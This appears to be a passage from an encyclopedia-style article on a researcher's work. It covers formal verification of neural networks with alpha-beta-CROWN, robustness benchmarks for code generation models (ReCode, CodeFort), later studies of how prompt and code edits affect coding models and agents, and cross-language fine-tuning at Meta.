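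A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, co-led by Huan Zhang and the student Xiangru Zhong, now develops alpha-beta-CROWN. Wang is not on the team lists for 2025 or 2026, but the program still uses beta-CROWN to handle split constraints.

### Rounding errors

The proofs that beta-CROWN is sound assume exact arithmetic. The program uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, and running the network also introduces rounding errors, which can vary with the software and the order of operations. If a computed lower bound is only just above zero, the real network may still violate the property. ReluVal's outward rounding protected against the verifier's rounding errors, but not the network's. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, while alpha-beta-CROWN's developers made no such claim in their entry.

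Rounding also complicates the competition's scoring. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it with a point just outside the input box, and both could be scored as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to lie strictly within the limits. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

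Rounding matters for these proofs only when the margin is small. If a lower bound exceeds zero by more than the total rounding error, the proof also holds for the network as it actually runs. But this requires knowing how large that error can be, and Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can search for the borderline inputs.

Tests can also expose unsound verifiers. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave no wrong answers on 100 competition problems with known answers. Its only result marked incorrect in 2026 came on SoundnessBench, a set of problems that its own team designed with hidden counterexamples. That category also includes missing counterexamples. The organizers eventually want to require verifiers to produce checkable proofs, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

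### Network size

In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that verifiers of this kind were limited to fairly small models, far from the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image network with 138 million parameters. But even a large network can be easy to verify if the input set is small enough, because there may be few unstable neurons to split.

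Much smaller networks can still be difficult to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 properties for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of all runs timed out, including 14% of those on the hardest network. Training for verifiability had also reduced accuracy. One of these networks, trained on CIFAR10, classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, and its verified accuracy was 35% for pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255.

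Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify because they contain operations more complicated than ReLU. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports them, but in 2026 it proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, but ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

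*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at a larger scale, bounding the next-word predictions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds cover only very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. They also depend on a safety multiplier, which had to rise from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate unsound results in tests. At a radius of 0.002, this increase reduced the share of verified cases from 54% to 40%. A multiplier chosen through tests gives weaker assurance than beta-CROWN's soundness theorem, which holds for every input in the set.

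### What the properties leave out

Defining safety by closeness in pixel values is narrow, because rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a lot without changing its meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that realistic threats may not fit a simple box, and that they had tested only image classifiers.

Later benchmarks cover a wider range of properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 80 problems in a 2026 set about whether neural controllers are stable. It also settled all 12 problems in another set, about whether a controller's safety certificate holds across its entire bounded state space instead of only near known examples.

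Translating an everyday requirement into a box is still difficult. One benchmark covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and its boxes include pixel combinations that no camera position would produce. Another covers chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether they are human, or asks for medical advice. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, converted them to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 418 of these boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may correspond to no real sentence, and a proof does not cover rewordings outside its box. The proofs apply only to the small classifier at the end of the process, not to the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

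## Code models at Amazon and Meta, from 2022

Wang joined AWS AI Labs in New York in May 2022 to work on code generation models. According to Wang's homepage and a profile on Researchr, a site that hosts conference pages, Wang led robustness research for CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant. On the homepage, Wang lists reliability, AI safety and the trustworthiness of large language models as a focus, but states no view on AI risk or regulation.

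Wang's main work on robustness was ReCode, which appeared at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing. With many others, Wang also co-wrote two Amazon papers on other qualities of code models. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2023, tests models in several programming languages. *Greener yet Powerful* (2023) presents a method for quantizing large code models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits, so that they take less energy to run but stay accurate.

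### How ReCode changes a prompt

A typical prompt for a code model contains a function's name, its inputs and a docstring that describes in ordinary language what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and tests check whether the code works. Sometimes an extra space or a slightly different function name leads to completely different code. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this weakness by changing prompts in ways that should leave the task the same and running the same tests on the resulting code.

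ReCode has more than 30 kinds of change, in four groups. Docstring changes add typos or random capitals, replace words with synonyms, alter the tense, or translate a sentence into German and back. Function-name changes alter names in similar ways or switch between naming styles, so that find_char_long becomes findCharLong.

For the syntax and format groups, the prompt also includes the first half of a correct solution, because programmers often ask a model to finish a function they have started. Syntax changes rewrite this code without altering what it does. They may rename a variable, turn a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop, replace a < b with b > a, or insert code that never runs. Format changes add blank lines, swap spaces for tabs, split a long line or turn the docstring into comments.

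One failure came from CodeGen-16B, a model with 16 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a function called remove_lowercase that removes lowercase letters from a string. It included examples with their answers, one of which turned "PYTHon" into "PYTH". The model completed the function correctly:

```
return "".join([i for i in str1 if i.isupper()])
```

This line goes through the string and keeps only the capitals, so P, Y, T and H stay while o and n disappear. ReCode then renamed the function removeLowercase and left the description as it was. The model now wrote:

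```
str2 = str1.lower()
return str2
```

This code makes every letter lowercase, so "PYTHon" becomes "python". The prompt still contained the right answer for that very input.

Such a failure counts against a model only if the changed prompt means the same as the original. ReCode leaves variable names and type names in docstrings unchanged, and Wang and colleagues also had five annotators who knew Python compare 150 pairs of original and changed prompts. The annotators scored each pair 0 if the meaning had changed completely, 0.5 if slightly, and 1 if it was the same. The average score was 0.92, and for 90% of the pairs a majority of annotators judged the meaning exactly the same. The changed prompts looked less natural than the originals, mostly because of typos.

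The remaining tenth includes some prompts that could mislead a person too. In one of ReCode's examples, the synonym tool replaces "string", a technical term for a piece of text, with "chain". Misleading prompts may therefore cause some of the failures ReCode counts.

### The worst-case pass rate

ReCode scores each model on its worst case. For each kind of change, ReCode makes s random versions of every prompt, usually five. The model gets credit for a problem only if its code passes the tests for all s versions. With one answer per prompt, the robust pass rate is the share of problems for which the model gets credit.

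The definition also covers models that write several answers. It extends pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The model writes n answers to each version, and Wang and colleagues compare the first answers to all the versions, then the second answers, and so on. If all s answers in r of these n sets are correct, the robust pass rate for that problem is

RPₛ@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

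where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen sets all contain a wrong answer. With n = 5 and r = 2, the rate is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for k = 1, and 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 for k = 2. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen models with 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters, InCoder models with 1 and 6 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. The table shows the results for the Python version of CodeGen-16B, which had the highest pass rates on unchanged prompts. The model got credit in a group only if it passed all five versions of every change in that group.

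| Type of change | HumanEval, unchanged | HumanEval, worst case | MBPP, unchanged | MBPP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

Syntax changes did the most damage, eliminating 93% of the model's successes on MBPP. This is a worst-case figure, since a problem counted as a success only if the model passed every changed version, and it is not the chance that a typical rewrite broke the model. Six kinds of syntax change with five versions each make up to 30 prompts per problem. A model with an independent 90% chance of handling each one would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time. Real failures are not independent, because some problems are harder than others, but the worst-case pass rate is still much lower than the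 pass rate on a typical changed prompt.

Larger models had higher worst-case pass rates. Across both problem sets and all four groups, the average rose from about 17% for the Python version of CodeGen-2B to 22% for CodeGen-16B. But the larger model was not proportionally more robust, because it also passed more of the unchanged prompts, and both models lost about half of their successes on average.

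### Training against the changes: CodeFort

Two years later, in *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to resist these changes. They fine-tuned three CodeGen models on public Python code, some of it altered with ReCode's changes. The first author, Yuhao Zhang, was an intern at Amazon, and the paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2024.

The simplest method is data augmentation, which replaces some of the training programs, here a quarter, with changed copies. A code model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so training on typos and dead code can teach it to write them. CodeFort therefore leaves these tokens out of the loss, so the model still reads them as context but is not trained to reproduce them.

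CodeFort treats renamed variables differently, keeping them in the loss so that the model learns to continue with the new name. If a loop variable is named b instead of i in the first half of a function, the second half has to use b as well.

CodeFort adds three further techniques:

- Batch augmentation trains on the changed copy alongside the original instead of replacing it.
- Logit pairing trains the model to make similar predictions on both copies. An inserted word shifts everything after it, so CodeFort first matches up the tokens that the two copies share and compares predictions only for those.
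- Name dropout hides some variable and function names from the model and trains it to make the same predictions without them.

The team tested the models on 1,138 problems from HumanEval and MBPP, with ten versions of each prompt for every kind of change. Averaged over the three models and four groups of changes, the worst-case pass rate was 14.79% after fine-tuning on unaltered code and 21.74% with CodeFort. About two thirds of the gain came on prompts with syntax changes, where CodeGen-6B's rate rose from 2.58% to 27.70%.

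Simple data augmentation accounted for most of the improvement. CodeGen-6B's average worst-case pass rate was 20.19% after training on unaltered code, 28.06% with data augmentation and 29.56% with the full method. CodeFort lowered the model's pass rate on unchanged prompts from 47.27% to 45.54%.

The gain was smallest for function names, averaging 0.88 percentage points, and was not statistically significant for the two larger models. CodeFort therefore did little to prevent failures like the one with remove_lowercase. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few renamed functions. They took both the training and test changes from the same benchmark, so it is unclear how well the models would handle other kinds of change.

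### Tests instead of proofs

ReCode and beta-CROWN both deal with worst cases, but only beta-CROWN covers every input in a set. Its verified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the share of inputs for which a network is robust. ReCode samples a few changed versions of each prompt and tests the resulting code. One failure shows that a model is not robust on that problem, but a model that passes on five versions could still fail on a sixth, so the worst-case pass rate is an upper limit. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of versions from one to ten, CodeGen-16B's performance losses grew.

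ReCode also selects changes at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones, so a deliberate attacker could probably find more failures. Wang and colleagues left such attacks for future work because they take more computation and make it hard to keep the prompts natural.

The tests of the generated code have gaps too. The completion that counted as correct for remove_lowercase keeps only capital letters, so it would turn "A1b" into "A" instead of "A1".

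A proof would be much harder to obtain for a code model than for an image classifier, because no natural set of numeric bounds covers all the ways to reword a sentence or rename a function. Code models are also far larger than the small transformers that are still difficult to verify with alpha-beta-CROWN.

### How newer models respond

The figures from ReCode and CodeFort describe models from around 2022. Later models write far better code, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that small changes affect them.

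In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) report that function names still matter. They gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Replacing a descriptive function name with "solved" cut pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points in prompts that already contained other edits.

By contrast, when the same experiment removed most of the problem description but kept the function name, models still passed about 85% of the time. When an edit reversed the task, for example from finding a maximum to finding a minimum, a median of 46% of the programs still passed the tests for the original task. The models seem to have recalled familiar solutions, with the function name as a cue.

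ReCode would not detect this because its changes are meant to keep the task the same. A model that ignored most of the prompt and reproduced a memorised solution could score very well. Wang and colleagues had warned that models might reach high worst-case pass rates by exploiting accidental patterns in the test problems.

Two broader studies also found that models did worse when code or prompts were altered. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assessed 26 models, including GPT-5, and found an average decline of 14.1% in predicting a program's output after edits that didn't affect what the code did. Some edited versions contained deliberately misleading comments. In *Brittlebench* (2026), word-level changes to prompts lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of openly available models. Paraphrasing lowered scores comparatively little.

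Many programmers now use coding agents, which search a whole codebase, edit files and run tests over many steps. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It kept the request unchanged and rewrote the surrounding code, using 14 kinds of change similar to ReCode's syntax group. Some changes added dead code containing keywords from the bug report, which could mislead an agent searching for them.

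Agents can give different results on identical tasks, so Mahmud and colleagues ran each task 20 times on the original codebase and once on each of 20 changed copies. They used 54 tasks from two benchmarks and tested each model with two agent programs, for 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The average success rate fell in 13 combinations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler agent program on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. With the same agent program on SWE-bench Verified, Opus's success rate fell by only 1.8 points.

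These losses are much smaller than ReCode's, partly because Mahmud and colleagues report the average over changed copies, whereas ReCode gives no credit for a problem if a single version fails. The success rate also doesn't reflect the added cost of successful runs, which on SWE-bench Verified was 4.0% to 22.9% higher on changed code, depending on the model and agent program. In one case, an agent found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and undid the changes before fixing the bug.

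### Meta and work across programming languages

CodeFort, from May 2024, lists Wang at AWS AI Labs. According to *Parallel-SFT* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), Wang was at Meta Superintelligence Labs by April 2026. Zhaofeng Wu, the paper's first author, did the work as an intern at Meta.

The paper is about programming languages for which there is little training data. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an existing Meta model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, tests score them, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. Training in one language improved results in that language, but it barely improved results in others and sometimes made them worse.

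Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on parallel programs, which do the same thing in different languages. They started with Python solutions to 3,111 programming problems. A larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, translated the solutions into other languages, and the team kept only translations that passed the problems' tests. They fine-tuned on eight languages and left out Go, PHP and Ruby to use them as unfamiliar test languages.

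For comparison, the team fine-tuned another model on the same amount of code in the same eight languages, but with each problem in only one language. After reinforcement learning in C++, the model that had seen parallel programs did better than this one in the three unfamiliar languages. After reinforcement learning in Python, it also outperformed models trained directly in the target language when that language was one of the eight.

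Equivalent programs also had more similar representations inside the model, even in languages not used in fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that this similarity helps skills carry over.

The method has limited practical benefit for writing code, because the same problems and tests work in any language and developers could train directly in Go or Ruby. It is more useful for code validation, in which a model judges whether an existing program is correct, because training for that task requires example programs in a particular language, and these may be scarce.
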